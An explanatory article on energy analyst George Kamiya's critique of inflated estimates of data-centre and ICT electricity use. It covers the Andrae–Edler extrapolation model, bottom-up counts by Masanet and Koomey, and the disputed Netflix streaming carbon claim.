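# George Kamiya's critique of inflated estimates of digital and ICT energy use

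## What did George Kamiya dispute, and how is digital energy use estimated?

George Kamiya is an energy analyst who studies how much electricity digital technology uses. He became known for disputing estimates he considered far too high, including forecasts that computing and communications would use a fifth of the world's electricity by 2025 and a widely repeated claim that watching half an hour of Netflix emits as much carbon dioxide as driving almost four miles. He began this work at the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that publishes energy statistics and forecasts, and has continued it as a consultant.

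Kamiya mostly disputes the method behind the high estimates. Forecasters multiplied the electricity once needed to handle a gigabyte of data by the traffic they expected years later. Equipment improves so fast that the old figure is soon too high, and a data centre's electricity use does not follow traffic closely anyway. Estimates based on installed machines or on companies' reported electricity use are much lower, and Kamiya holds that events have proved them right.

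Old data can inflate estimates of digital energy use because efficiency improves quickly. In Popular Science's *The link between your internet use and carbon footprint*, Kamiya estimated that five-year-old statistics could inflate a result fourfold or more. The trends he cited in the IEA's *The carbon footprint of streaming video* (2020) roughly match that figure. Computing efficiency had doubled every 2.7 years since 2000, which is a 3.6-fold improvement over five years. The energy that networks need per unit of data had halved every two years, which is a 5.7-fold improvement over the same span.

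In the same 2020 piece, he thought it increasingly likely that efficiency gains would fall behind the growth in data, partly because of machine learning, so he was not arguing that demand would stay flat. Data centres' electricity demand rose 17% in 2025, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

### Kamiya and the other people in the dispute

Kamiya spent eight years at the IEA and led its analysis of the energy and climate impacts of digitalisation, according to the OECD's speaker page *George Kamiya*. The climate news site Carbon Brief published his fact-check of the Netflix claim, Kamiya (2020), *Factcheck*, in February 2020, and the IEA republished it the next month. After leaving the IEA, he co-wrote two longer studies. *Energy Consumption in Data Centres and Broadband Communication Networks in the EU*, by Kamiya and Bertoldi (2024) for the European Commission's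 research service, estimates that the EU's data centres used 45–65 TWh in 2022, or 1.8–2.6% of the region's electricity, and that its telecommunication networks used 25–30 TWh. *Data Centre Energy Use*, by Kamiya and Coroamă (2025), reviews more than 100 publications on data centres for a group of governments that co-operate on energy efficiency. Kamiya also commented on a draft of the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), which lists him as an independent consultant.

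Describing Kamiya as "independent" needs a qualification. Reuben College's undated profile, *George Kamiya*, lists him as Director of Climate Insights since 2023 at the GSMA, the trade association of mobile network operators, alongside his consulting. Network operators have an interest in low estimates of how much energy networks use. It is unclear whether he still held the post when he wrote the 2025 review, but that review does not cover networks. People paid by the industry also do not always produce low estimates, since the highest forecasts in the dispute came from an employee of Huawei, which makes network equipment.

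That employee is Anders Andrae. In 2015, he and Tomas Edler published a paper whose worst case had data centres using nearly 8,000 TWh in 2030. The Shift Project, a French think tank, adapted their model in 2019 and applied it to online video. Replying to Kamiya, the Shift Project (2020) admitted making an error in an interview but stood by its reports.

Jonathan Koomey of Koomey Analytics, formerly of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, and Eric Masanet of the University of California, Santa Barbara, estimate energy use by counting equipment and reach conclusions close to Kamiya's. Their 2021 commentary in *Joule* explains how researchers come to exaggerate the internet's energy use. Koomey (2021), in *Our new article published today in Joule*, says its main lesson is that growth in data traffic need not mean growth in energy use, because energy use also depends on how fast efficiency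 improves. Masanet told UC Santa Barbara's news service that they were not dismissing concerns about the internet's energy use. He receives research funding from Amazon, according to Deccan Herald's *The internet eats up less energy than you might think*.

### What the figures measure

Three parts of information and communication technology (ICT) use electricity: data centres, which are buildings full of servers and storage; the networks that carry data; and users' devices, such as phones, laptops and televisions. People argue about how much electricity "the internet" uses while counting different combinations of these parts. A forecast for all of ICT will be higher than one for data centres alone, and journalists have often confused the two.

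A kilowatt-hour (kWh) is the energy a 1,000-watt heater uses in an hour, and a terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kWh. The world's data centres used around 200 TWh in 2018, about 1% of all electricity, according to the IEA's commentary *Data centres and energy*.

Energy intensity is the electricity used per unit of service, for instance per gigabyte sent or per hour of video watched. It is not fixed like a physical constant. Kamiya and Coroamă compare two early estimates for sending a gigabyte across the internet, 136 kWh from a 2004 paper by Koomey and colleagues and 0.0064 kWh from a 2011 paper by Baliga and colleagues. The first is about 20,000 times the second. Seven years of technical progress explain a factor of about ten. The rest came from different system boundaries and from differences in method, which biased one estimate upward and the other downward.

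A system boundary is the list of what an estimate includes and leaves out. For example, analysts can choose whether to count cryptocurrency mining as data centre use, because it runs on specialised computers in large halls. The IEA's 2024 estimate for data centres in 2022 was 350 TWh without mining and 460 TWh with it. Someone who compares one of those numbers with another study's total, without checking what each includes, can find about a third more consumption only because the definitions differ.

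### Why anyone has to estimate

Analysts can look up energy use for steel or road transport, but most countries have no separate figure for data centres because governments usually record their electricity use within the much larger category of commercial buildings. Ireland is an exception because its statistics office publishes data centres' metered consumption. Kamiya and Bertoldi could therefore report that data centres used 18% of the country's electricity in 2022.

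The EU has begun to fill the gap by requiring operators of data centres with more than 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy performance each year. The European Commission collects the results in a database, described in its *Energy performance of data centres*. Only about 770 facilities, roughly 36% of those eligible, took part in the reporting behind a June 2025 assessment, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration (IIR) in *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*. In November 2025 the Commission was still relying on an IEA estimate for the EU's total and acknowledged in *Data centres energy-hungry challenge* (2025) that it had no precise consumption data.

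### Three ways to get a number

**Bottom-up models** estimate energy use from the number of machines and the power each draws. If a small country has 100,000 servers drawing an average of 300 watts each, they draw 30 megawatts in total. To account for cooling and power supply, analysts multiply this by power usage effectiveness (PUE), a data centre's total electricity use divided by the part that reaches its computing equipment. A PUE of 1.5 raises the total to 45 megawatts, or about 0.39 TWh over the 8,760 hours of a year. Real models also include storage drives and network switches, and track how long each type of machine stays in service.

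The advantage of this method is that each term represents something specific, so an analyst can calculate what happens if cooling improves or operators keep their servers for longer. But the work is slow, and the best data on shipments are often proprietary and expensive, so outsiders cannot always check the result. Kamiya and Coroamă point out that AI has made the method harder, because servers now differ so much that a sample from some data centres is less representative of the others. Kamiya and Bertoldi have less confidence in versions that start from floor space or the number of buildings, since neither is a good indicator of electricity use.

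**Aggregated totals** add up electricity use that companies or countries have already measured or estimated, without modelling individual machines. For example, if three operators report 4, 3 and 2 TWh and together hold 60% of the market, their 9 TWh scales up to 15 TWh for the whole market. The data are usually good and easy to update, but the scaling is less reliable. If the three operators actually hold 75% of the market, the estimate drops to 12 TWh. Company reports also tend to include offices and warehouses along with data centres, and they seldom break down power use within a data centre, so they are a poor basis for projecting future use. Most writers call this method "top-down", but Kamiya and Coroamă dropped the term because energy modellers already use it for models driven by factors such as economic growth.

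**Temporal proxy extrapolation** is Kamiya and Coroamă's name for the method they distrust. The analyst takes a starting figure from one of the other methods, picks a stand-in for demand such as data traffic, and projects it forward together with an assumed energy intensity. Suppose data centres use 10 TWh today and traffic grows 25% a year for ten years, to 9.3 times its present level. What happens to electricity then depends on how fast the intensity falls:

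| Assumed yearly fall in energy intensity | Electricity use after ten years |
|---|---|
| 20% | 10 TWh |
| 10% | 32 TWh |
| 5% | 56 TWh |

All three rows have the same starting point and the same traffic. They differ only in one assumption, whose effect compounds over time. Nobody has good evidence about that assumption ten years ahead.

The method is transparent and takes few resources, and anyone who disagrees with the 5% can substitute another number. Bottom-up modellers also have to extrapolate when they forecast, since they must guess how many servers the industry will buy. Kamiya and Coroamă respond that server shipments at least count the equipment that uses electricity, whereas traffic is only a proxy, because the amount of computing a server does has no fixed relation to the data that leaves the building. They rate studies that depend mainly on such proxies as generally low in quality,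 especially when the projections run beyond two or three years, and they advise all modellers not to project more than five years ahead.

### From "Dig more coal" to the "tsunami of data"

The dispute predates Kamiya's career. On 31 May 1999, *Forbes* published "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming", by Peter Huber and Mark Mills. They estimated that the internet already used 8% of US electricity, and all computers and chips about 13%. They thought it reasonable to project that half the grid would be powering the digital economy within a decade.

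Huber and Mills's forecast now serves as a warning against extrapolation, but it started from a bottom-up count, and the problem was its inputs. They assumed that a typical PC with its peripherals used 1,000 watts. Two Berkeley Lab researchers, writing to *Forbes* with colleagues from an industry association and the US Environmental Protection Agency, put a PC and monitor at about 150 watts and said the article had doubled the number of PCs in businesses. *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999) includes their letter, along with months of argument between Mills and Lovins, an energy analyst. The article's arithmetic is also loose. Huber and Mills wrote that a PC used twelve hours a week consumes "about 1,000" kWh a year, but the total is 624 kWh at 1,000 watts and 94 kWh at 150 watts.

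Lovins also attacked the funding, because a group set up by the Western Fuels Association, a coal interest, had sponsored part of the research. Mills acknowledged the sponsorship. He had a reasonable defence of his starting point, however, citing a 1995 federal survey that attributed 4% of national electricity use to computers in commercial buildings. His own model attributed 6% to all computers.

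The forecast has no such defence. Kamiya and Coroamă report that US data centres more than doubled their electricity use between 2000 and 2008, but still reached only almost 2% of the national total. The comparison is a little unfair, since Huber and Mills had also counted PCs and chip factories. But even tripling the 4% in Mills's survey and adding the 2% gives only 14%, far below the forecast of half the grid. Coal-fired generation in the US fell by nearly two-thirds between 1999 and 2023. Koomey and his colleagues wrote their 2004 paper to counter the *Forbes* figures, but its estimate of 136 kWh per gigabyte also proved much too high.

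The next wave of high estimates came in the late 2010s. *Data centres to consume three times as much energy in next decade* (Bawden, 2016), an early example published in *The Independent*, put data centres' 2015 consumption at 416 TWh. The IEA's estimate for 2024, after several years of rapid growth, is 415 TWh.

In late 2017, the journalist John Vidal interviewed Andrae for Climate Home News' *'Tsunami of data' could consume one fifth of global electricity by 2025*. The phrase "tsunami of data" was Andrae's. He said ICT could use 20% of all electricity by 2025 unless efficiency increased dramatically, and he also described a best case in which efficiency kept improving. The story's figures don't quite match, because Vidal put the industry's 2025 demand at 1,200 or even 3,000 TWh, while a fifth of the world's electricity would have been at least 4,000 TWh.

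Other coverage soon dropped the condition. The World Economic Forum's *Why your smartphone is contributing to climate change* (2017), published the same December, said the industry "would" be using approximately 20% of the world's electricity by 2025. TechCentral.ie's *Data 'tsunami' to absorb 20% of world electricity* (2017) left even the "could" out of its headline. The IEA's *Data centres and energy* responded directly to the "tsunami" headline, reporting that data centres' electricity use had been flat since 2015 while internet traffic tripled.

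A 2018 news feature in *Nature*, written by a staff journalist, did more lasting damage by including Andrae and Edler's results. The feature had not been peer reviewed, but it appeared in *Nature*, and other researchers cited it as they would a study. Kamiya and Coroamă found that by February 2025 the feature had over 1,000 citations on Google Scholar and the 2015 paper had nearly 1,500.

Andrae published lower projections in 2019 and 2020, but they spread much less widely. In 2021, the trade publication DatacenterDynamics came across claims that data centres and communications could use 8% or even 20% of the world's electricity by 2030, where earlier claims had given the year as 2025. Its journalists thought the numbers were too high and traced them to Andrae, who agreed, for the podcast *Episode 3 Anders Andrae, Huawei Technologies*.

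## How did Andrae and Edler reach 8,000 TWh, and what do Koomey and Masanet do differently?

Andrae and Edler (2015), in *On Global Electricity Usage of Communication Technology*, estimated data centres' electricity use with one short equation, which they applied to each year from 2011 to 2030. They took the previous year's electricity, multiplied it by the growth in data traffic, and took off a percentage for better efficiency:

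E(t) = E(t−1) × [T(t) ÷ T(t−1)] × (1 − g)

E is the electricity that the world's data centres use in year t, T is the traffic they handle, and g is the yearly efficiency gain, the percentage by which electricity use per unit of traffic falls. The equation has no term for the number of machines, and g combines the gains from better chips, better cooling and fuller servers.

### Rebuilding the forecast

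Andrae and Edler measured traffic in exabytes. An exabyte is a billion gigabytes, so 1 TWh per exabyte is the same as 1 kWh per gigabyte. In their "expected" case, data centres handled 1,400 exabytes in 2010 and used 0.14 TWh for each, or 196 TWh in total.

By 2030, traffic reaches 107,000 exabytes, about 76 times the 2010 level. Electricity use per exabyte falls by 10% a year until 2021, then by only 5% a year from 2022 because Andrae and Edler expected progress in chips to slow down. The first eleven years bring it down to 31% of the 2010 level, and the next nine leave 63% of that, or just under 20%. Multiplying 196 TWh by 76.4 and then by 0.198 gives about 2,960 TWh, close to the published 2,967.

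The other two cases work the same way:

| | Best | Expected | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity in 2010 (TWh) | 189 | 196 | 199 |
| Traffic in 2030 (exabytes) | 80,000 | 107,000 | 156,000 |
| Yearly efficiency gain to 2021 | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| Yearly efficiency gain from 2022 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Electricity in 2030, recalculated (TWh) | 1,140 | 2,960 | 7,940 |
| Electricity in 2030, published (TWh) | 1,137 | 2,967 | 7,993 |

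The best and worst cases differ sevenfold in 2030. Traffic accounts for a factor of about two and efficiency for a factor of 3.4. The slowdown in efficiency gains after 2021 also has a large effect. If the best case had kept its 15% gain until 2030, it would have ended at about 420 TWh instead of 1,140.

Andrae and Edler calculated that electricity use per exabyte would have to fall 17-fold between 2015 and 2030, or about 17% a year, to keep data centres' total electricity use at its 2015 level. They expected only a fourfold fall. In all their scenarios, electricity use per exabyte falls by less than 17% each year, so total use rises.

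The paper's abstract also gives a worst case in which all communication technology, including televisions and the manufacture of equipment, uses 51% of the world's electricity in 2030. Data centres use about 13% in that scenario. Even Mytton and Ashtine, in *Sources of data center energy estimates*, a review of 258 estimates from 46 publications, attribute the 51% to data centres alone.

### Counting the machines instead

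In February 2020, Masanet, Koomey and colleagues published *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* in *Science*. They used a bottom-up count and called the often-cited extrapolations simplistic.

Their model works out the stock of servers, storage drives and network equipment from shipments and typical lifetimes. It also separates data centres by world region and by type, including the cloud companies' very large "hyperscale" buildings, as Northwestern University's *Data centers use less energy than you think* (2020) explains. This matters because the overhead for cooling and power supply, measured by PUE, varies with both.

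The count came to 194 TWh in 2010 and 205 TWh in 2018, a rise of 6%. Over the same eight years, data-centre traffic grew 11-fold and the number of compute instances grew 6.5-fold, according to Koomey's *Our article on changes in data center electricity use* (2020). A compute instance is a virtual machine, which is software that behaves like a separate computer but shares a physical server with others.

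Koomey's figures show why electricity use hardly changed. The number of servers needed per workload fell by a factor of five, so 6.5 times as many workloads required only 30% more servers. PUE fell by 25%. If the average server's power draw had stayed the same, these two changes would have cut servers' electricity use, including overheads, by about 2%. But storage drives used at least 2.6 times as much electricity as in 2010, because capacity grew 26-fold while the electricity per terabyte fell almost tenfold.

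Masanet and Lei (2020), in *How much energy do data centers really use?*, name three causes of the plateau in data centre energy use that an extrapolation from traffic can't show: more efficient equipment, software that lets many applications share a server, and the move of computing into large cloud data centres with very efficient cooling.

A total of this kind is also useful for checking other claims. Masanet and Lei tested the common claim that data centres emit as much carbon dioxide as aviation, about 900 billion kg a year. Dividing that by the data centre total of 205 billion kWh gives 4.4 kg per kWh, more than four times the emissions of an average coal-fired power plant, so the claim would be false even if every data centre ran on coal.

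### How far apart are the two methods?

The two studies start from almost the same electricity use in 2010, 196 and 194 TWh, so the baseline doesn't explain why their later estimates differ. Mytton and Ashtine found that extrapolations in the wider literature also start close to bottom-up estimates, then quickly diverge.

If electricity use rose 6% while traffic rose 11-fold, each unit of traffic in 2018 used a little under a tenth of the electricity it had used in 2010, a fall of about 25% a year. At the 10% a year Andrae and Edler expected, each unit would have used 43% of the 2010 amount. A forecaster who knew the 2018 traffic exactly but assumed a 10% annual fall would have predicted about 920 TWh, roughly four and a half times what Masanet and colleagues found.

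This comparison is approximate because the traffic figures may not cover the same thing. Andrae and Edler counted data moving within and between data centres as well as data going to users, whereas Masanet and Lei describe a more than tenfold increase in data crossing the internet. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the 11-fold figure. Andrae and Edler put growth in their own traffic series at about 25% a year. At that rate, efficiency would have had to improve by about 19% a year to keep electricity use as flat as Masanet and colleagues found, which is more than even the best case allowed.

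The 205 TWh estimate is also somewhat uncertain. Kamiya and Coroamă report that the Borderstep Institute in Germany, which also counts equipment, estimated 310–330 TWh for 2018, excluding cryptocurrency mining. Borderstep scaled up its global figure mainly from European data. Mytton, in *Extrapolation of data center energy estimates*, attributes part of the gap between the two estimates to disagreement over how much work had moved from old data centres to the cloud. If Borderstep is right about 2018 and Masanet and colleagues are right about 2010, electricity per unit of traffic still fell by about 21% a year.

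The IEA's figure of about 200 TWh for 2018 agrees with the low estimate but doesn't independently support it, because the IEA's model and the one in *Science* were both developed from the same study of US data centres. A better check is the estimate of 223 TWh for 2020 by researchers at Ericsson and Telia, who relied largely on what the biggest operators reported.

The bottom-up group was less accurate about future energy use. Mytton and Ashtine report that it projected about 210 TWh for 2023 by continuing current trends. Kamiya and Coroamă now put that year at 300–380 TWh, so the projection was at least 30% too low. Koomey had said there was enough potential to absorb the next doubling of demand for computing, provided industry and policymakers kept pushing for efficiency. Masanet and Lei warned in March 2020 that AI in particular might outpace efficiency gains later in the decade.

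A better efficiency rate would not have made the 2015 equation reliable either. With the expected traffic and a 25% efficiency gain every year until 2030, it gives less than 50 TWh, while the IEA estimates 415 TWh for 2024. A rate that fits the past decade can be badly wrong for the next one, and the equation doesn't show when the rate will change.

### Four pitfalls

In their 2021 commentary, Koomey and Masanet described four common mistakes in estimates of the internet's energy use. They were writing about the whole field, and Masanet admitted to encountering the same pitfalls in their own work. All four descriptions closely fit Andrae and Edler's 2015 model.

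One pitfall is oversimplification. Every model leaves things out, but UC Santa Barbara's *Internet Energy Analysis Pitfalls* says that models that underestimate efficiency improvements in data centres often overestimate growth in the centres' energy use. Andrae and Edler's equation uses a single percentage to represent all these improvements. They simplified because they judged the subject too large to measure every type of equipment, and they said they didn't know in detail how each device and its use would change.

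Another mistake is to assume that energy use rises in proportion to data traffic. Koomey and Masanet compare the internet to a train, which uses most of its energy to move itself, so doubling the passengers doesn't double the energy it needs. Networks likewise use a lot of electricity however much data they carry. Data from two operators support this. In a chart from the commentary, which Mytton reproduces in *Approaches to calculating network / website energy and carbon*, data traffic more than tripled after 2016, while network energy use fell by 2.4% at Telefónica and by 50% at Cogent.

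The analogy works better for the short run than the long run, because a railway that keeps gaining passengers will eventually buy more trains. Over several years, energy use depends on whether new equipment is efficient enough to make up for the extra capacity. The analogy also describes networks, not data centres, although Andrae and Edler used the same form of equation for fixed networks, with the same efficiency rates.

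Koomey and Masanet also warn against projecting too far ahead. Masanet thinks projections for information technology stop being accurate after a few years, and Andrae and Edler projected fifteen. Cisco, the network equipment company, had estimated that traffic within and between data centres would grow 23% a year up to 2018, and Andrae and Edler extended that rate to 2030. The long projection explains only part of their error, because their expected case was already too high for 2015, the year they published. It was 397 TWh, and the Ericsson and Telia researchers later estimated 220 TWh.

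The last pitfall is overgeneralisation, or applying a growth rate from one part of the system to all of it. Masanet's example is cloud computing. Many cloud companies' energy use grew rapidly in the 2010s while traditional data centres shrank, so extrapolating from the cloud companies would have given the wrong total.

Andrae and Edler similarly assumed that the efficiency of data centres would improve at about the same rate as that of fixed networks. To support the 5% a year in their worst case, they cited the American operator Verizon, whose target for its own network came to about 6% a year. They also had figures from Telecom Italia, whose electricity use per unit of data had fallen by more than 22% a year between 2010 and 2013, across a mix of networks and data centres. They used 22% for mobile networks but not for data centres. One Italian company would also have been a weak basis for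 a global rate, but its record should have made them doubt 10% as the expected value.

### How the numbers spread

The Shift Project updated the model's assumptions for its 2019 projections, but still put data centres' electricity use in 2015 at 400 TWh, almost the same as Andrae and Edler's expected case. Its projections therefore started from nearly twice what data centres were using. It gave 559–593 TWh for 2017, nearly three times what Masanet and colleagues found for 2018, and its scenarios for 2025 ranged from 760 to 2,040 TWh.

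The Shift Project's later estimates were much lower. In 2021 it estimated 393 TWh for 2019 and projected 560–740 TWh for 2025, including cryptocurrency mining. In its 2024 edition, it projected 556–656 TWh for 2025 and 771–1,204 TWh for 2030. Kamiya and Coroamă raised their grade from "low" to "low-medium" for the two later editions because those editions reflect newer trends in technology and efficiency. The grades are, as they say, their own judgement and not the result of a scoring formula.

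Like the Shift Project, Liu and colleagues at Beijing Normal University reused Andrae and Edler's model. They adapted it in 2020, changing the assumptions about PUE, and estimated 600–800 TWh for that year. Their estimate is close to the Shift Project's 2019 projection of 650–900 TWh for 2020, but the two don't independently confirm each other because both started from the same model.

Belkhir and Elmeligi (2018), in *Assessing ICT global emissions footprint*, took a different route to high numbers. They used an older estimate of data centres' electricity in 2008, about 254 TWh, and increased it by 12% every year until 2040, following a market research company's projection. This is simpler than Andrae and Edler's method, since traffic and efficiency don't appear separately at all. Growth of 12% doubles the total about every six years:

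| Year | Data centres' electricity use (TWh) |
|---|---|
| 2008 | 254 |
| 2017 | 704 |
| 2020 | 990 |
| 2030 | 3,070 |
| 2040 | 9,550 |

On this path, data centres would have used about 790 TWh in 2018, nearly four times the bottom-up figure. Belkhir and Elmeligi's best-known result is that ICT's greenhouse gas emissions could exceed 14% of the world's 2016 total by 2040 "if unchecked". That estimate also covers devices and networks, so the data centre error inflates the 14% figure but doesn't by itself refute it. Their path was already far too high for 2018, so the assumption of no future action doesn't fully explain the overestimate.

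### Andrae's revisions and his reply

Andrae and Edler's 8,000 TWh comes from their worst case, which they called "exorbitant, however not totally unrealistic" and thought economics would probably prevent. They expected communication technology as a whole to fall somewhere between their best and expected cases. For data centres, the midpoint of those two cases in 2030 is about 2,050 TWh, roughly a quarter of the worst-case figure.

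Andrae and Edler also checked their model against the evidence they had. Their expected case was close to a 2013 estimate by the equipment maker Alcatel-Lucent that data centres used about 325 TWh a year. The bottom-up count that contradicts both figures came out five years after their paper.

Andrae then lowered the forecasts. One of his 2019 papers cut the 2030 figure for data centres to 974 TWh, a third of the original, though another that year put it at 1,929 TWh. In 2020 he kept 974 TWh as the expected case and added a best case of 366 TWh. On the DatacenterDynamics podcast, he argued that people should look at the benefits of digital technology. He thinks the internet prevents far more emissions than it causes, by replacing physical services.

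But in *New perspectives on internet electricity use in 2030*, Andrae argues that other researchers overestimate how much power the industry can save in the coming decade. He thinks they rely too much on past electricity use as a guide and assume that chips can go on improving "forever". He calls a 20% annual fall in electricity per bit until 2030 hugely optimistic.

The 20% figure was not optimistic for the 2010s, since the bottom-up results imply about that much or more. Andrae has a better case about the years that followed, because PUE cannot fall below 1 and a company can move its old servers to the cloud only once. Masanet and Lei also worried about the 2020s, and they called for investment in new computing, storage and cooling technology to avoid a steep rise in energy use. The two sides disagree much more about what had happened up to 2018 than about whether efficiency gains might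 slow.

Andrae also conceded the main point about method, writing that data traffic may not be the best proxy for computing's electricity use and that the number of operations computers carry out, together with the energy per operation, looks more promising. Counting operations would tie his forecasts more closely to the work data centres do, though he would still have to guess how quickly the energy per operation will fall.

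## Does half an hour of streaming emit as much as driving four miles?

No. Kamiya estimates that half an hour of Netflix in 2019 caused about 18 grams of carbon dioxide emissions, as much as driving a conventional car 100 metres. He was checking a claim that it caused 1.6 kilograms, about 90 times as much. Most of the difference came from a unit conversion error and old figures for network energy use.

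### From an interview to the headlines

In October 2019, a journalist from the news agency AFP asked Maxime Efoui-Hess of the Shift Project about the energy used by half an hour of online video. Efoui-Hess did the sum in his head from a spreadsheet. Donovan (2019), in *Chill your Netflix habit, climate experts say*, reported his answer as 1.6 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent, the same as driving 3.9 miles.

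Efoui-Hess meant the figure as an average for all online video. But AFP's headline named Netflix, and the New York Post, CBC, Deutsche Welle and others repeated the figure as the emissions from watching 30 minutes of Netflix.

Koomey (2020) disputed the claim a month before Kamiya's fact-check. *Go ahead and watch a movie on Netflix!* put the emissions from half an hour of streaming at less than 20 grams, "probably much less". Koomey had looked into the claim for the BBC, but his post doesn't show the calculation. Kamiya published his assumptions and a calculator, so the Shift Project could answer him point by point.

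### Kamiya's four corrections

To estimate the electricity used to stream an hour of video, the Shift Project multiplied the data sent by the energy that data centres and networks use per gigabyte, then added the energy used by the viewer's device. Kamiya found a problem with every part of this calculation.

The Shift Project assumed a bitrate of 3 megabits per second, which is 1.35 gigabytes an hour, but mistakenly treated it as 3 megabytes per second in its spreadsheet. A byte is eight bits, so the result was 10.8 gigabytes an hour. Correcting this cuts the estimated electricity use from 6.1 to 0.78 kWh per hour and the estimated emissions from 3.2 to 0.4 kg. The corrected bitrate is a little low for Netflix, whose streams averaged about 1.9 gigabytes an hour.

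Kamiya calculated data centres' electricity use per gigabyte from Netflix's reported electricity consumption and its subscribers' viewing habits. The Shift Project's figure was about 35 times higher.

Kamiya estimated that the Shift Project overstated the energy networks use per gigabyte by a factor of about 50. For mobile networks, it used 0.9 kWh per gigabyte, while recent peer-reviewed estimates for 4G were 0.1–0.2 kWh. Per hour of viewing, the factor is about 37, because the Shift Project's corrected bitrate is lower than Netflix's.

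Unlike the others, the last error lowered the estimate. The Shift Project assumed that people watched half their video on phones and half on laptops, but Netflix said that 70% of its viewing was on televisions. A 50-inch television uses about 100 times as much electricity as a phone, so the Shift Project's figure for devices was about four times too low.

The two estimates then break down roughly as follows, using the percentages and ratios that Kamiya and the Shift Project published:

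| Electricity per hour of video (kWh) | Shift Project, with the bitrate corrected | Kamiya |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 0.014 | 0.055 |
| Networks | 0.66 | 0.018 |
| Data centres | 0.10 | 0.004 |
| Total | 0.77 | 0.077 |

Generating Kamiya's 0.077 kWh emits 36 grams of carbon dioxide on the world's average electricity mix. Devices account for 72% of the electricity, networks for 23% and data centres for 5%. His figure for devices is probably slightly low because he left out set-top boxes and games consoles, for which he had no usage data.

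These figures are averages, and they vary by device and country. When someone streams on a phone, data transmission uses more than 80% of the electricity because the phone itself uses so little. In France, where about 90% of electricity comes from low-carbon sources, half an hour of streaming emits around 2 grams of CO2.

### Why 82 grams became 36

Kamiya's first version, in February 2020, gave a central estimate of 82 grams per hour. He cut this to 36 in November, mainly by changing how he dealt with networks.

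In February, Kamiya used a figure of about 0.058 kWh per gigabyte for networks, or 0.11 kWh for an hour of Netflix. In November he switched to an estimate per hour of viewing, which lowered the network figure to 0.018 kWh and accounts for nearly all of the reduction in his total. He also had new data on viewing hours, which roughly doubled the hours over which he spread Netflix's electricity, but this made little difference because data centres were a small part of the total.

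The new approach came from Jens Malmodin, a researcher at the network equipment maker Ericsson. Fixed networks draw almost the same power whatever the traffic, so an estimate per gigabyte greatly exaggerates how much energy use a high-quality stream adds.

*Carbon impact of video streaming* (2021), from the Carbon Trust, a London company that advises on cutting emissions, gives the numbers in Malmodin's model. The network constantly draws 6.5 watts for each fixed broadband line, not counting the home router. Moving from standard definition to 4K sends seven times as much data but adds only about 0.8 watts. The per-gigabyte method would put the increase in network energy at sevenfold.

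The energy use of mobile networks depends much more on traffic. In the same model, switching a phone from the lowest to the highest data setting raises transmission emissions more than sixfold. In slides for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, Manner also writes that fixed equipment doesn't use energy in proportion to its load, "but cellular is different". Kamiya assumed that only 5% of Netflix viewing used mobile networks, so energy per hour is a suitable measure for his average. It would be less suitable for a service that people mostly watch on mobile connections.

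The revision doesn't mean that networks used less electricity than Kamiya had thought. He changed how much of it he attributed to video.

### Does the Netflix cross-check work?

Kamiya also compared the Shift Project's figure with Netflix's reported energy use. If 167 million subscribers each watch two hours a day, they watch about 122 billion hours a year. At the Shift Project's corrected rate, that would use 94 TWh, which Kamiya describes as 200 times the 0.45 TWh Netflix reported for 2019.

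This comparison is unfair because the 94 TWh includes networks and viewers' televisions, while Netflix's figure covers its own operations and the data centres it uses. The same comparison would make Kamiya's own estimate look too high, since 0.077 kWh an hour comes to 9.4 TWh, about 21 times what Netflix reported.

Netflix's reported electricity use should be compared with estimates for data centres alone. Data centres account for five percent of Kamiya's 9.4 TWh, or 0.47 TWh, which is consistent with Netflix's figure. The match is expected, because the methodology in the IEA's version of the article shows that Kamiya derived his data-centre figure from Netflix's reported electricity use. The comparison is a more useful test of the Shift Project's estimate, whose data-centre part comes to about 12 TWh. That is some 26 times too high for Netflix, a large error but much smaller than a 200-fold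 one.

### The Shift Project's reply

The Shift Project responded in June 2020, before Kamiya's revision. It accepted that 1.6 kg was wrong but pointed out that the number came from the interview and wasn't in its reports. The spreadsheet behind its 2019 report did contain the faulty conversion, but the mistake changed the estimate of emissions from all online video by about 1%. The Shift Project had based that estimate on the volume of data and used the bitrate only to work out how long people's devices were on, and devices made up very little of the total.

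This is a good defence against the first correction, but not against the others. A total calculated from data volume depends heavily on the energy assumed per gigabyte, which Kamiya disputed. The Shift Project was therefore wrong to say that nobody contested its reports' results.

It also calculated that the unit mistake explained 90% of the gap between the two estimates. That is true of the difference in kilograms, since correcting the mistake lowers the Shift Project's estimate from 1.6 kg to 0.2 kg, and Kamiya's February range was 0.028–0.057 kg. But the corrected estimate was still four to seven times as high as Kamiya's February range, and about eleven times as high as his revised estimate.

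The remaining dispute was almost entirely about networks, as The Shift Project itself showed. When it replaced the network figure in its model, 0.488 kWh per gigabyte, with Kamiya's 0.058, the result fell within his range.

The Shift Project defended its corrected figure of 0.4 kg per hour by citing a peer-reviewed 2014 study with a similar result, but that study described American streaming in 2011. Kamiya held that the energy needed to transmit data halves every two years, which would put it at one-sixteenth of its 2011 level by 2019. The Shift Project assumed that efficiency improved by only 10–15% a year and argued that higher video quality offset much of the gain. Quality did rise, but a 2011 figure is weak support for an estimate of emissions in 2018 or 2019.

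The Shift Project also noted that Kamiya's own scenarios differed by a factor of 32, from 0.037 kWh an hour for low-quality video on a phone over Wi-Fi to 1.2 kWh for 4K on a phone over 4G. That spread mostly reflects different ways of watching, not uncertainty about the average. His February range for the average was much narrower, at 0.12–0.24 kWh, and the Shift Project's 0.77 kWh was well above that range.

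### Who should answer for the fixed electricity?

If a network draws nearly the same power with or without one more viewer, there is no obvious way to decide how much of that power to attribute to that viewer. The Carbon Trust compares the problem to dividing a bus's fuel use among its passengers. One method divides the total fuel by the total passenger-kilometres and assigns each passenger the average for every kilometre they travel. The other assigns each passenger a fixed share plus the small amount of extra fuel needed to carry them.

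The second method describes the immediate effect of choosing 4K. It is less suited to the long run, because operators build networks for the busiest hours. If enough people choose 4K, operators install more equipment, which then draws power all day. *Assessing VoD pressure on network power consumption* (2023) models this for video on demand by adding hardware to a minimal network as peak demand grows. *Energy consumption of data transfer* uses a similar model and finds that higher video resolution raises total electricity use even though the energy per gigabyte falls.

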